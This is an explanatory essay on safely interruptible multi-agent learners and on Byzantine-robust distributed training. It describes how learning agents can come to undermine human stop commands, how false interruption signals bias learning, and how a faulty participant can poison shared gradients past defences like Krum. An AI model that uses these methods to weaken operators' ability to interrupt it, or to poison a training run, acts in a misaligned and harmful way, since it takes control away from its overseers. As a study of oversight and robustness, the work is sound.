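The exploration condition is harder to meet with several agents, because a joint action learner has to try every combination of actions. In the worst case, the operators try to interrupt every agent at every step, so a rare combination occurs only if all the agents escape interruption and explore at the same moment. El Mhamdi and colleagues give a schedule in which each agent's exploration rate and the chance that a stop command fails both shrink as one over the m-th root of n, where m is the number of agents and n is the number of visits to the state. In the worst case, they shrink too fast. With two agents, each one escapes and explores with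 a probability proportional to 1/n, and both do so together with a probability proportional to 1/n². The sum of 1/n² over all visits is finite, so some combinations would occur only a finite number of times.

Replacing the m-th root with the 2m-th root repairs this, and for a single agent it reduces to Orseau and Armstrong's square root. But it also makes the cars ignore more stop commands. With the constants set to 1, two agents still ignore 10 percent of stop commands after 10,000 visits, compared with 1 percent for a single agent. Ten agents would ignore 63 percent. El Mhamdi and colleagues also give a logarithmic schedule, which satisfies the condition as it stands for any number of agents. They add that real operators won't interrupt every agent all the time, so faster schedules may be good enough in practice. A reviewer asked for experiments to show how much faster, but the published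 paper has none.

The theorems apply only to agents that keep a table over a finite number of states and can observe the state of the whole system, although Maurer, another co-author, told EPFL that the method works however complicated the system is and however many robots it contains. Large applications use neural networks instead, and an update for one state then changes the values of others. El Mhamdi and colleagues warn that such a network may overfit to the states that interruptions push the agents into.

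### From values to actions

Even with a correct table, Bob's car has to choose a distance, and the right choice depends on whether Adam will brake. Suppose the car predicts this from past frequencies, as Claus and Boutilier's learners did, with a separate count for each distance. It finds that Adam brakes 30 percent of the time when Bob's car keeps its distance and never when it tailgates. Weighting its four correct values by these frequencies gives 8.2 for keeping a distance and 9 for tailgating, so it tailgates.

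So a car can satisfy the theorem and still learn the dangerous habit. El Mhamdi and colleagues recognize that such forecasts let interruptions influence the policy again. They propose extending the definition so that the update condition covers every quantity the policy depends on, which would rule out the car's count of how often Adam brakes.

Other ways of choosing don't need a forecast. If the agents cooperate and there is one best combination of actions, each can take its own action from that combination. In the table, the best combination is worth 10, and in it Bob's car keeps its distance. El Mhamdi and colleagues also recommend minimax, which means choosing the action with the best worst case. Keeping a distance is worth at least 4 and tailgating at least 3, so under minimax Bob's car also keeps its distance, however often Adam brakes.

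But minimax is a poor choice when agents need to coordinate. If two agents earn 1 for matching actions and 0 otherwise, either action earns 0 in the worst case. An agent can guarantee itself an average of at most 0.5, by choosing at random. Two agents that trusted each other to play the same action could earn 1 every time.

### Learners that see only their own actions

El Mhamdi and colleagues use a matching game to show that a neutral rule isn't enough for independent learners. Agents a and b each choose action 0 or action 1. The game has one state and a discount factor of 0, so agent a's value for an action is an estimate of how often b makes the same choice.

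Suppose b prefers action 0 and explores at a rate of 0.1. Half of its random choices are also 0, so it plays 0 with probability 0.95. Agent a's values settle around 0.95 for action 0 and 0.05 for action 1, so a plays 0. Now b's operator forces b to play 1 nine times in ten. Agent b still prefers 0 but plays it with probability 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095. Agent a's values move to 0.095 and 0.905, and action 1 becomes its better action, although nobody has interrupted a.

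| Agent b's preference | Operator forces b to play 1 | Agent a's value for 0 | Agent a's value for 1 | Better action for a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0 | Nine times in ten | 0.095 | 0.905 | 1 |
| 1 | Never | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 1 | Nine times in ten | 0.005 | 0.995 | 1 |

The paper's proof uses the case where b already prefers action 1. With exploration rate ε, b plays 0 only if it is not interrupted and happens to pick 0 at random, which has probability (ε/2)(1 − θ). When a plays 0, its value for that action rises if b also plays 0 and falls otherwise. The probability of an upward step therefore depends on θ, which violates the update condition. This is enough for the proof, but a's better action in this case is 1 with or without the interruptions, so the practical harm is easier to see when b starts out preferring 0.

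The change in agent a's preference can outlast the interruptions. Suppose the reward for matching on action 1 is only 0.5, while the reward for matching on action 0 is still 1. Under the interruptions, action 1 is worth 0.905 × 0.5, or about 0.45, to agent a, and action 0 is still worth 0.095. Agent a switches to action 1, and b then learns that action 1 is better for it as well. When the operator stops interrupting, neither agent can get a higher reward by switching back alone, so both continue to receive about half their earlier reward.

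Interrupting both agents can prevent them from coordinating. Suppose that in the original game, one operator forces a to play 0 nine times in ten, and another forces b to play 1 just as often. Agent a learns to prefer 1 because b mostly plays 1, and b learns to prefer 0 because a mostly plays 0. If the operators then stop and the agents follow what they have learned, still exploring at a rate of 0.1, they match only 9.5 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for a coordinated pair. Claus and Boutilier had observed that in simple games like this one, uninterrupted learners end up playing an equilibrium even if their values keep changing. El Mhamdi and colleagues conclude that independent learners lose even this weak form of convergence once operators can interrupt them.

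An independent learner can't correct the error by itself, because it can't distinguish a low reward caused by b's operator from one caused by b's own policy. El Mhamdi and colleagues propose telling every agent when an interruption has occurred, so that each agent can leave that step out of its learning.

### An operator who means harm

Adam brakes out of caution, but El Mhamdi and colleagues also consider an Adam who wants Bob's car to learn something dangerous. He could do this by braking whenever Bob's car keeps its distance and driving on whenever it tailgates. The frightened Adam follows the same interruption rule, so Bob's car receives the same rewards and learns the same habit in both cases. A defence that relied on judging the operator's motives would have no evidence to distinguish them.

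El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore borrow from distributed computing and present safe interruptibility as resilience to a Byzantine operator, so the definition's conditions must hold for every trigger and every interruption policy, however malicious.

A Byzantine operator is weaker than a Byzantine participant in a shared training run, who can send the others any false data. Adam can override only his own car's actions, and those actions have real effects, such as making Bob's car slow down. The proof for joint action learners relies on this limit because it assumes that every agent sees the true actions and rewards. The definition doesn't stop a malicious Adam from steering the cars into some states more often than others, or from causing a crash by braking hard.

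### Adam's fear

The interruption rule in this model is fixed in advance. El Mhamdi and colleagues describe Adam by a function that equals 1 if his car is going fast and Bob's isn't too close, and 0 otherwise. This function includes Adam's own decision about whether to brake. Orseau and Armstrong had been careful to keep the human's decision out of their function. In their model, I and θ describe how the agent responds once somebody has pressed the button, and they treat the probability that a human presses it separately.

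But Adam's decision changes with experience. He presumably braked freely until Bob's car started to follow closely, and then learned not to. He is therefore a third learner, but the model has no table of values for him. The theorem still holds for joint action learners, because a joint action has the same consequences however Adam came to choose his part of it. However, the theorem protects only the cars' learning, and the definition doesn't cover Adam's ability to brake.

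A car can satisfy the update condition perfectly and still learn to tailgate. Suppose that driving in the slipstream of Adam's car saves energy, and the designers reward this with 2 extra points. Tailgating now earns 11 points and keeping a distance earns 10, even if Adam never brakes. The car behind will learn to tailgate, and Adam will be just as afraid to brake in the snow. Dynamic safe interruptibility removes the distortion caused by Adam's own braking, but leaves any other cause of his problem in place.

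Counting interruptions would not reveal the problem either. Once Bob's car tailgates all the time, Adam stops braking and the number of interruptions falls to zero. An engineer reading the logs could easily conclude that the cars no longer need supervision.

More recent guidance defines interruptibility by what the operator can do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) requires that humans can safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and that the agent can't tamper with the means of doing so. The cars fail this standard because Adam can't use his brake safely, even though it works and nobody has tampered with it.

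*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) adds that a system for stopping individual agents should also be able to stop the work they have delegated to others. The proposal concerns delegated tasks, but a similar mechanism would help with the two cars. If Adam's brake command also slowed Bob's car, Adam could brake without fear of a collision, however close Bob's car was. With braking on 30 percent of all stretches, keeping a distance would earn 8.2 and tailgating 7.2, so Bob's car would keep its distance even as an ordinary independent learner.

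This would require the cars to pass commands to each other. A reviewer pointed out to El Mhamdi and colleagues that cars of different brands may not exchange any information, and they accept this in the published paper. They conclude that agents that don't communicate at all may not be able to achieve safe interruptibility, and that cars would need common rules for communication to do so.

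## Removing interrupted experience: a repair and its price

An independent learner goes wrong because its log mixes steps on which the other agents followed their own policies with steps on which an operator overrode them. El Mhamdi and colleagues propose sending each agent a signal at the end of every step, before it updates its values, to indicate whether an operator interrupted any agent during that step. If so, all the agents leave the step out of their learning.

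The signal is a single bit that doesn't identify the interrupted agent or reveal any agent's actions, so the agents can keep the small tables of independent learners. El Mhamdi and colleagues consider the signal realistic because agents already receive a reward and a new state from the environment after each step and could receive the signal the same way.

### One bit after every step

Write E for the sequence of experiences eₜ, each made up of a state, an action, a reward and a next state. Let Θₜ be 1 if an interruption took effect at step t and 0 if none did. The processing function that removes the interrupted steps is

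P_INT(E) = (eₜ) for all t with Θₜ = 0

Capital Θ indicates whether an interruption took effect at a given step, while θ is the probability that a triggered interruption takes effect. If Adam presses the brake and his car doesn't respond, as must occasionally happen for it to explore, Θ is 0 and the agents learn from the step as usual.

Removing interrupted experience fixes the example of the two cars. When Adam braked on 30 percent of the stretches where he had room, Bob's car valued keeping its distance at 8.2 and tailgating at 9. If Bob's car drops the stretches on which Adam braked, every remaining stretch at a safe distance earns 10, so the car keeps its distance.

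In the matching game, agent b prefers action 0 and plays it with probability 0.95 when left alone. Suppose operators interrupt each agent independently on 90 percent of steps, forcing a to play 0 and b to play 1. Both agents are then free on 1 percent of steps. On those steps b still plays 0 with probability 0.95, so if a learns only from them, its values settle at 0.95 for action 0 and 0.05 for action 1, as they would without interruptions. If a also started out preferring 0, the pair still match 90.5 percent of the time after the operators leave. Learning from the full log would have reduced this to 9.5 percent.

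This game has only one state, and both agents discard the same steps. The experience they keep is therefore statistically the same as in a game without interruptions, but they gather it 100 times more slowly.

### Why the remaining steps can be trusted

The argument depends on the order of events within a step. The current state determines whether something triggers an interruption, and a random draw determines whether it takes effect. Then the agents act, and only after that does the environment produce rewards and a next state. Write a for one agent's own action and u for the actions of the others. Once we know the state and all the actions, the outcome tells us nothing more about whether there was an interruption:

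P(Θ | s, a, u, r, s′) = P(Θ | s, a, u)

From this, El Mhamdi and colleagues derive their main lemma. Among the steps that remain, the probability of each reward and next state, given the state, the agent's own action and everyone's current tables Q, doesn't depend on θ. Removing the interrupted steps amounts to conditioning on Θ = 0, which gives

P(s′, r | s, a, Q, Θ = 0) = Σᵤ π(u | s) · P(s′, r | s, a, u)

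Here π is the policy the other agents follow when nobody interrupts them, which their current tables determine. The right-hand side doesn't contain θ, so in Bob's case the formula depends on the policy of Adam's car, not on Adam's interruptions.

A reviewer suspected that one step in the proof lacked a condition on the joint action. The step is correct as printed in the preprint, because it simply applies the chain rule of probability.

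The lemma leads to the theorem that independent learners satisfy dynamic safe interruptibility if they drop interrupted steps, use a neutral learning rule and explore enough. The proof is the same as for joint action learners, except that it needs the lemma because an independent learner doesn't see u.

The learning rule still has to be neutral, because deleting interrupted steps doesn't fix ordinary Sarsa. When the warehouse robot goes outside, nobody has interrupted it yet, so that step stays in the log. On rainy days, the update for that step still uses the return indoors that the operator imposed, so the robot learns to stay inside as before.

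### When deletion misleads

Orseau and Armstrong's warning about deleting interrupted trips seems to contradict the theorem. They cite a counterexample from a short post, *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*, which El Mhamdi and colleagues also cite. The post uses abstract states, but its values fit a robot that chooses between two paths. The level path always earns 1/2. On the cliff path, the robot gets through half the time and earns 2/3. Otherwise it ends up at the cliff edge and earns nothing. The cliff path earns 1/3 on average, so the robot should take the level one.

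Now suppose an operator interrupts the robot every time it reaches the edge, and an engineer deletes the whole episode.

| Result of taking the cliff path | True probability | Probability in the remaining data |
|---|---|---|
| Gets through, earns 2/3 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Reaches the edge, earns 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The data no longer show that the path can end at the edge. The robot now prefers the cliff path, so it reaches the edge, and needs the operator, more often than before. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the engineer deletes the interrupted experience from that too. With these numbers, the robot starts to prefer the cliff path once the operator interrupts more than two thirds of its visits to the edge.

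The rule proposed by El Mhamdi and colleagues avoids this because it removes single steps. When the operator intervenes at the edge, the agents drop the step the robot takes from there. The step that brought the robot to the edge stays in the log, since the interruption came later, and the estimate for the cliff path remains 1/3.

A software error could easily erase this difference. If it attached each signal to the preceding step, the log would omit exactly the steps that led to the edge, and the bias would return.

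The lemma can also fail when steps are too long. Suppose one step covers a kilometre of road, and Adam brakes when his car begins to slide on ice halfway along. The state at the start of the step didn't include the ice, so the ice is part of the step's outcome, and Adam's decision to brake depends on that outcome. Deleting interrupted steps then removes icy kilometres from Bob's log and leaves mostly dry ones. If each step covered only a few metres, the ice would be part of the state before Adam reacted, and the lemma would apply.

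### How much experience is left

The agents discard every step in which any of them was interrupted, even if the interrupted agent was on the far side of the city and had no effect on the others. If operators interrupt each of m agents independently with probability p, the agents can learn from a share (1 − p)ᵐ of their steps. With ten agents and p = 0.1, about 35 percent of the steps remain. With fifty agents, about half a percent remain, and with a hundred, about 1 step in 38,000.

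A reviewer told El Mhamdi and colleagues that this rule seemed "overly strong" and asked what would change if the agents shared a model of the interruption process. The published paper doesn't pursue the idea, but the reasoning behind the lemma seems to permit a milder rule, under which an agent drops only the steps on which an operator interrupted another agent. An agent knows which action it executed, so interrupting that agent alone doesn't distort what it learns about the action. In the matching game, the milder rule would let each agent learn from 1 step in 10 instead of 1 in 100, but it would hardly help with a hundred agents.

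The loss is greatest in the situations where operators intervene most. If Adam brakes whenever there is snow, the cars learn about snow only from the times his car ignores the brake, and those become rarer as θ rises. A single Q-learner in Adam's position could at least learn the value of braking from the other snowy stretches, but under the paper's rule it discards them.

The proof that the agents try every combination of actions infinitely often counts only the steps on which no agent is interrupted and all of them explore at once. Deleting the interrupted steps therefore removes nothing the proof relied on, but the steps it does count are rare, which is a further drawback. At an exploration rate of 0.1, five agents explore together on 1 step in 100,000, even if nobody interrupts them. If each has two actions, there are 32 combinations, and a particular one comes up this way about once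 in 3.2 million steps. This is the worst case, because many combinations also occur when only some of the agents explore.

The published schedule based on m-th roots shrinks too fast to ensure even this for two or more agents. The mistake comes from the preprint's appendix, which multiplies two probabilities that each shrink as 1/n but gives the product a denominator of n instead of n².

If the constants are set to 1 and operators always try to interrupt every agent, the expected number of usable steps after the first visit is about 0.64, however long training lasts. The corrected schedule, with 2m-th roots, makes the expected number grow without limit, but so slowly that a million visits to a state yield about 14 steps on which every agent is free and exploring.

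The logarithmic schedule is slower still when there are many agents. After a million steps, two agents are both free and exploring on about 1 step in 36,000, and five agents on about 1 in 250 billion. The proof must also account for the time it takes to reach a given state. For two agents in an environment where any state is at most five steps from any other on average, the proof's lower bound on the chance of reaching a state and trying a given combination there is below 1 in 10⁵⁰ after a million steps. Real agents would do far better than this bound. Still, an event guaranteed to happen infinitely often may happen rarely or never in a training run that stops after a million steps.

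EPFL's article describes a practical way around the problem, with shuttle buses in the Swiss city of Sion as the example. Engineers would simulate the buses and the city, let the system learn there, and then install the trained algorithm in a real vehicle with a low exploration rate. Random actions in a simulation endanger nobody, so operators have little reason to interrupt. What the vehicles learn then depends on how well the simulation reproduces the people and traffic of Sion.

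### One update at a time

Even with unlimited data, interruptions can still tip the agents towards one equilibrium, because they affect which experiences the agents have.

Suppose two robots start in a hall and each chooses left or right. If they choose the same side, they enter that room and do a job together. Once they have learned the jobs, the one in the left room gives a reward of 12 and the one in the right room gives 10. If they choose different sides, they get no reward. Operators often interrupt the robots in the hall and send both to the right. The robots exclude the interrupted steps from their learning, but they still learn from what they do in the right room, where nobody interrupts them. They therefore master that job first and begin to rate going right above going left.

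Once both robots prefer right and explore at a rate of 0.1, each finds its partner on the right 95 percent of the time. Ignoring discounting, right is worth 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 to each robot, and left is worth at most 0.05 × 12 = 0.6, even if both have learned the left-hand job perfectly. Neither robot gains by changing alone, so they stay with the job with the lower reward, even though every update satisfied the definition.

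Neural networks make this uneven experience more harmful, because training mostly on the right-hand room can also spoil the estimates for the left-hand one. El Mhamdi and colleagues suggest changing experience replay, in which an agent stores past experiences and repeatedly trains on samples of them. The agents would sample more often from periods when nobody had interrupted them for a long time. The researchers think this is likely to solve the overfitting, and that using data more efficiently could also make up for some of the extra exploration. But with several learners, stored experiences go out of date as the other agents learn.

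Many networks also have a memory that carries information from one step to the next, and leaving a step out of training doesn't remove its information from that memory. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) studies the effect in a single drone. Temporary overrides made it harder to recover task information from the network's internal state and raised the risk of a collision after the override ended. Three network designs that took account of interruptions were less affected, and performed no worse without interruptions.

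No published experiment seems to test the deletion rule with several interrupted learners, so the case for deletion rests on the proof and on small examples. Later work has addressed other questions. Langlois and Everitt extended the theory to many other ways of modifying an agent's actions, but only for a single learner. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) uses "interruptible" for language-model agents that can cope when a user changes the task halfway through, which is a different problem.

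### If the signal is wrong

The proof assumes that the signal is always correct, and small errors can undo the repair. In the matching game, an operator forces b to play 1 nine times in ten, and nobody interrupts a. If the signal misses one interruption in ten, then out of every 100 steps, a keeps the 10 on which b was free and 9 on which it wasn't. Agent b plays 0 on 9.5 of these 19 steps, so both of a's actions have a value of 0.5, and a no longer has a reason to prefer action 0. If the signal misses more interruptions than this, a switches to action 1. Free steps are so scarce here that even a few unmarked interruptions make up a large part of the remaining data.

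False reports of interruption can do as much damage. Suppose nobody interrupts either agent, but b's manufacturer reports an interruption whenever the two fail to match. Agent a then drops every step that earned nothing and learns a value of 1 for both of its actions. This is the same bias as in the cliff-path case, because the reports depend on the outcome. A car maker could likewise use false reports to erase the delays its cars cause from every other car's log.

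*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that developers build override mechanisms outside the agent's own reasoning, with system-level privileges. If the same mechanism also sent the interruption signal, a learning agent could not suppress or invent one. But the other cars would still have to trust whoever ran the mechanism. The theorem's guarantee covers a Byzantine operator, but not a Byzantine participant who lies about when interruptions occurred.

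## One faulty participant in shared training

A car maker that sends false interruption signals is an example of an old problem in distributed computing, which is how the honest members of a system can act correctly when others lie. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) presents this problem as a story about generals camped with their army around an enemy city. The generals can communicate only by messenger and must agree on a plan, although some of them may be traitors. The generals stand for computers, and the traitors stand for the computers that lie, called Byzantine participants.

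### Three generals and one traitor

Suppose one of three generals is the commander, who orders his two lieutenants to attack or retreat. If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant must carry out his order. If the commander is a traitor, the loyal lieutenants must still all do the same thing. To detect a lying commander, the lieutenants tell each other what order they received.

The first lieutenant receives an order to attack, but the second reports that the commander told him to retreat. If the second lieutenant is lying, the commander is loyal and the first lieutenant must attack. But the commander may instead be the traitor and have given them different orders. The first lieutenant sees the same messages either way, so he has to attack in both cases. By the same reasoning, a loyal second lieutenant ordered to retreat has to retreat, whatever the first one reports. If the commander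 is the traitor, the two loyal lieutenants therefore do opposite things. Further messages don't help, because the traitor can keep sending messages that fit both explanations.

Adding a fourth general solves the problem. Each of the three lieutenants sends the order he received to the other two, then follows the majority of the three versions he has. If one lieutenant is a traitor, each of the others still has two true copies of the commander's order. If the commander is the traitor, all the lieutenants report honestly, so they end up with the same three versions and the same majority.

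Pease, Shostak and Lamport had already shown in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* that 3f + 1 machines are needed in general to tolerate f faulty ones, so more than two thirds of the generals must be loyal. This bound assumes that messages arrive unaltered, that the receiver knows who sent them and notices if one is missing, and that a lieutenant can misreport an order. With unforgeable signatures, 2f + 1 machines are enough. The receiver can notice a missing message only if there is a limit on how long delivery can take. Without such a limit, a slow machine looks the same as a crashed one, and Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in 1985 that no deterministic procedure can then guarantee agreement if even one machine may crash.

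### How one participant can set the average

When machines train a model together, the server starts each round by sending out the current parameters x. Each of the n participants returns a gradient Vᵢ based on a sample of its own data, and the server combines the gradients with an aggregation rule F:

x ← x − η · F(V₁, …, Vₙ)

The number η sets the step size, and F is usually the average. In federated learning, the participants keep their data on their own devices and send only updates. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) points out that phones and personal computers are less predictable than machines in a data centre and may be open to coordinated attacks.

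If the server is reliable, this setting is easier than the generals' problem in one respect, because everybody reports to the same place and a traitor can't tell different members different things. But the server has to find a good update, and it can't simply look for matching reports, because honest participants using different samples send different gradients. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) note in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that the participants could all compute the gradient from the same sample, but that this would defeat the purpose of sharing the work.

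In a model with one parameter and ten participants, nine honest participants might each send a gradient of 1 while the tenth sends −59. The average is then (9 − 59) / 10 = −5 instead of 1, so the server moves the parameter five times as far as it should, in the wrong direction.

The tenth participant can set the average to any value. If the honest values add up to S, it can make the average of all n values equal U by sending nU − S, which here is 10 × (−5) − 9 = −59. Blanchard and colleagues proved that a single participant can do this to any weighted sum whose weights are all nonzero. They assume the worst case, in which faulty participants know what everyone else has sent and can work together. Even without that knowledge, a broken machine that sends a huge number can ruin the update by accident.

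The median, or middle value, of the ten numbers is still 1. As long as fewer than half of the participants are faulty, the median lies within the range of the honest values. The server can also use a trimmed mean, which works similarly by dropping the highest and lowest few values and averaging the rest. *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* (2026) applies these ideas to networks in which independent evaluators score the output of language models. A dishonest evaluator in such a network corresponds to the faulty participant.

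When a model has many parameters, the server can take the median of each one separately, but the result may be unlike anything the participants sent. If three honest participants send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the median of every parameter is 0. The model stops learning, even though the average, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), is a usable update.

### Krum

Blanchard and colleagues instead select one of the submitted gradients and use it whole. Two colluding participants can defeat the obvious selection rule, which is to choose the gradient with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. One sends a very distant gradient, which pulls the average towards it, and the other sends a gradient equal to the new average. The server selects this second gradient because the average is the point with the smallest total squared distance.

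The Krum rule scores each gradient by its distance from its nearest neighbors and ignores more distant gradients. The server first measures the squared distance between every pair of gradients. For each gradient, it then adds up the squared distances to the nearest n − f − 2 others, where n is the number of participants and f is the largest number of faulty ones it must tolerate. The server uses the gradient with the lowest total.

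The following example has seven participants and f is 2, so each score covers the three nearest neighbours. The honest participants' values average 1.0, and the two colluders send 11 and 61.

| Value sent | Sender | Total squared distance to all others | Krum score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Honest | 3,772 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | Honest | 3,715 | 0.26 |
| 1.0 | Honest | 3,700 | 0.21 |
| 1.2 | Honest | 3,673 | 0.17 |
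| 1.4 | Honest | 3,646 | 0.45 |
| 11 | Faulty | 3,000 | 288 |
| 61 | Faulty | 20,500 | 9,628 |

The simpler rule picks 11, and Krum picks 1.2.

Krum requires 2f + 2 < n, so it tolerates up to three faulty participants out of ten. At most f of the n − f − 2 neighbours that count towards a gradient's score are faulty, so at least n − 2f − 2 are honest, and the condition ensures that this number is at least one. Krum can still select a forged gradient, but only if its score is no higher than those of the honest gradients, which limits how far it can be from them.

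What Blanchard and colleagues proved is that the selected gradient points, on average, in roughly the same direction as the true one. This holds only if the honest gradients aren't too noisy. Write g for the true gradient, d for the number of parameters and σ for the typical noise in each parameter. The condition is

C · √d · σ < ‖g‖

where ‖g‖ is the length of g and C depends on n and f. With ten participants and three faulty ones, C is about 9.1, so the noise in each parameter must be less than about a ninth of the typical size of a gradient entry. Participants can reduce the noise by averaging over more examples, but it falls only with the square root of their number. If the noise from one example is ten times the size of a typical entry, each participant needs about 8,300 examples per round.

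Krum also discards every gradient but one. MultiKrum keeps more of them by averaging the m gradients with the lowest scores. In the table, the five lowest scores belong to the honest participants, and their gradients average exactly 1.0. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) adapted the scoring so that both rules work whenever fewer than half of the participants are faulty. No rule can work when half are faulty, because if five participants send 1 and five send −1, the server can't tell which five are honest.

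Engineers have generally preferred MultiKrum, but for years nobody had proved that it was robust. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, supplied the first proof. They measure a rule by the worst possible value of this ratio:

(squared distance between the rule's output and the honest average) / (variance of the honest gradients)

With ten participants, three of them faulty, their theorems put this worst case between 1.3 and 10.2 for Krum and between 3 and 7.8 for MultiKrum with m = 7. MultiKrum has the better guarantee, but the ranges overlap, so its true worst case may not be better. The same paper gives a minimum for the worst case of any aggregation rule, f / (n − 2f), which is 0.75 here.

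### Hiding in a million parameters

Krum compares total distances, and in a large model a total distance can hide a large error in one parameter. Suppose a model has a million parameters and two honest gradients typically differ by 0.01 in each. The squared distance between them is 1,000,000 × 0.01² = 100, while the squared distance from the honest average to each honest gradient is about 50.

An attacker can send the honest average with 7 added to one parameter. This adds 49 to its squared distance from each honest gradient, bringing it to about 99. The forged gradient is then slightly closer to the honest gradients than they are to each other, so Krum may well select it, even though one parameter is wrong by 700 times the normal difference. With 100 million parameters, the attacker could add 70.

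El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018), in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, pointed out this room for attack, which grows as √d. They argued that proving convergence is not enough, because the error of a neural network has many low points, some much worse than others. An attacker who can push a few parameters hard may steer training towards a bad one, in which case training still converges, consistent with the theorem, but the resulting model doesn't work.

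Their remedy, Bulyan, adds a check on each parameter. As *FedGraM* (2025) describes it, the server first applies a rule such as Krum repeatedly, selecting one gradient each time, until it has n − 2f gradients. For each parameter, it then finds the median of the selected values and averages the n − 4f values closest to that median.

With eleven participants, two of them faulty, the server selects seven gradients and, for each parameter, averages the three values closest to the median. At least five of the seven gradients are honest, so the median is an honest value or lies between honest values. In the parameter where the attacker added 7, the forged value is therefore not among the three averaged. According to El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, Bulyan reduces the attacker's leeway from order √d to order 1/√d.

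But Bulyan needs at least 4f + 3 participants to tolerate f faulty ones, so it tolerates 24 out of 100, compared with 48 for Krum. It also doesn't stop an attacker from sending slightly false updates. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) cites attacks that get past the standard defences, and concludes that a robust aggregation rule alone can't guarantee robust training.

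Some of these attacks add a small bias in the same direction every round. Suppose the noise in an honest participant's gradient has a size of 1 and the attacker shifts the update by 0.5. The shift is hard to notice in a single round. But over 100 rounds, the random noise adds up to only about 10, because much of it cancels out, while the bias adds up to 50. A common defence is for each participant to send a running average of its recent gradients. This removes much of the noise in honest participants' gradients, which makes the attacker's bias easier to detect.

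A server that contacts only some of the participants each round may also, by chance, pick a group in which at least half are faulty, and no aggregation rule can protect that round. If 200 of 1,000 phones are faulty and the server picks 20 at random, this will happen in roughly one round in 400. *Theoretical Foundations* notes that several earlier guarantees for this setting assumed that more participants take part in each round than there are faulty ones in total, which here would mean contacting more than 200 phones every round.

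### When honest participants disagree

The rules so far treat an unusual gradient as suspicious. This makes sense if all participants draw their data from the same source, but hospitals, for example, see different patients. Suppose ten hospitals train a diagnostic model, and one parameter matters only for a rare disease. Seven hospitals have no patients with the disease and send a gradient of 0 for that parameter. The other three are in a region where the disease is common and send 1. The server must allow for up to three faulty hospitals.

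If the three hospitals that sent 1 are faulty, the honest average is 0. If three of the hospitals that sent 0 are faulty instead, the honest average is 3/7, or about 0.43. The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, just as the first lieutenant received the same messages whichever general was the traitor. The median and Krum both return 0, so if the three hospitals that sent 1 are honest, the model learns nothing from their patients.

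This example also explains the minimum of 0.75 that Bareilles and colleagues give. A robust rule has to return 0, or it would be wrong in the first case, where the honest hospitals all agree. In the second case, returning 0 gives a squared error of (3/7)², which is exactly 0.75 times the variance of the honest values.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, turned the argument into a lower bound for the whole of training. Write δ for the share of participants that are faulty, and ζ² for a limit on the average squared distance between an honest participant's gradient and the honest average. Let L be the average error on the honest participants' data. For any training algorithm, there are cases in which the final model x̂ satisfies

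E‖∇L(x̂)‖² ≥ c · δ · ζ²

where c is a positive constant. At the best model, the gradient ∇L is zero, so the bound means that training stops short of it. More computation can't help, because the bound doesn't depend on how long training lasts. It does go to zero if nobody is faulty or if the honest participants all have the same gradient.

*Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) uses the same kind of proof. It constructs two training problems that have different best models but for which a robust aggregation rule can return the same result at every step. *Robust Distributed Learning* (2023) adds that no meaningful guarantee is possible unless something limits how much the honest participants differ, and that the usual limit can fail even in least-squares regression.

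Robust rules can do harm even when nobody is faulty. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a network to recognize handwritten digits on 20 honest machines. Each successive digit was rarer than the one before, and the machines held different digits. Plain averaging reached about 99 percent accuracy. Networks trained with Krum and two kinds of median reached 80 to 90 percent, which meant that they had learned only the two or three most common digits. An engineer who saw only that fairly high accuracy could miss that the network had not learned most of the digits.

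An attacker can also exploit the disagreement without sending anything unusual. In another experiment, 5 of 25 participants copied the gradients of one honest participant, which gave that participant's data too much weight. The server can't filter out the copies, because they are identical to an honest gradient. The digits were equally common in this test, but the participants again held different ones.

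Karimireddy and colleagues propose a remedy called bucketing, in which the server randomly divides the gradients into groups, averages each group, and applies the robust rule to the averages. The averages are more alike than the original gradients, so the rule is less likely to discard an honest minority. But one faulty gradient corrupts its whole group. With groups of two, 5 faulty participants out of 25 can corrupt 5 groups out of 13, which raises the faulty share from 20 to 38 percent. The table shows the accuracy in percent.

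| Aggregation rule | Nobody faulty, some digits rare | With bucketing | Copying attack | With bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8 | 98.7 | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| Krum | 89.9 | 93.3 | 37.3 | 53.2 |
| Median of each parameter | 80.4 | 95.6 | 64.3 | 78.6 |
| Geometric median | 82.6 | 97.3 | 78.9 | 91.2 |
| Centred clipping | 98.8 | 98.8 | 91.5 | 92.6 |

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the gradients. Centred clipping starts from a guess at the average and limits how far each gradient can pull the result from that guess. It did well here because it reduces the influence of unusual gradients without discarding them, but someone has to choose the limit. Plain averaging also did well, but only because this attacker copied an honest gradient. A participant who sent −59 would have pulled the average toward that value.

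The lower bound has an exception. A very large model may be able to fit every honest participant's data at once. If it can, the honest gradients all shrink towards zero as training nears the best model, so a participant who keeps sending large ones is easy to spot. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that, under a condition of this kind, training can reach the optimum if the share of faulty participants is small enough. In the hospital example, a large model could learn to recognize the rare disease without getting worse at anything else. But if two hospitals gave different diagnoses for identical scans, no model could fit both.

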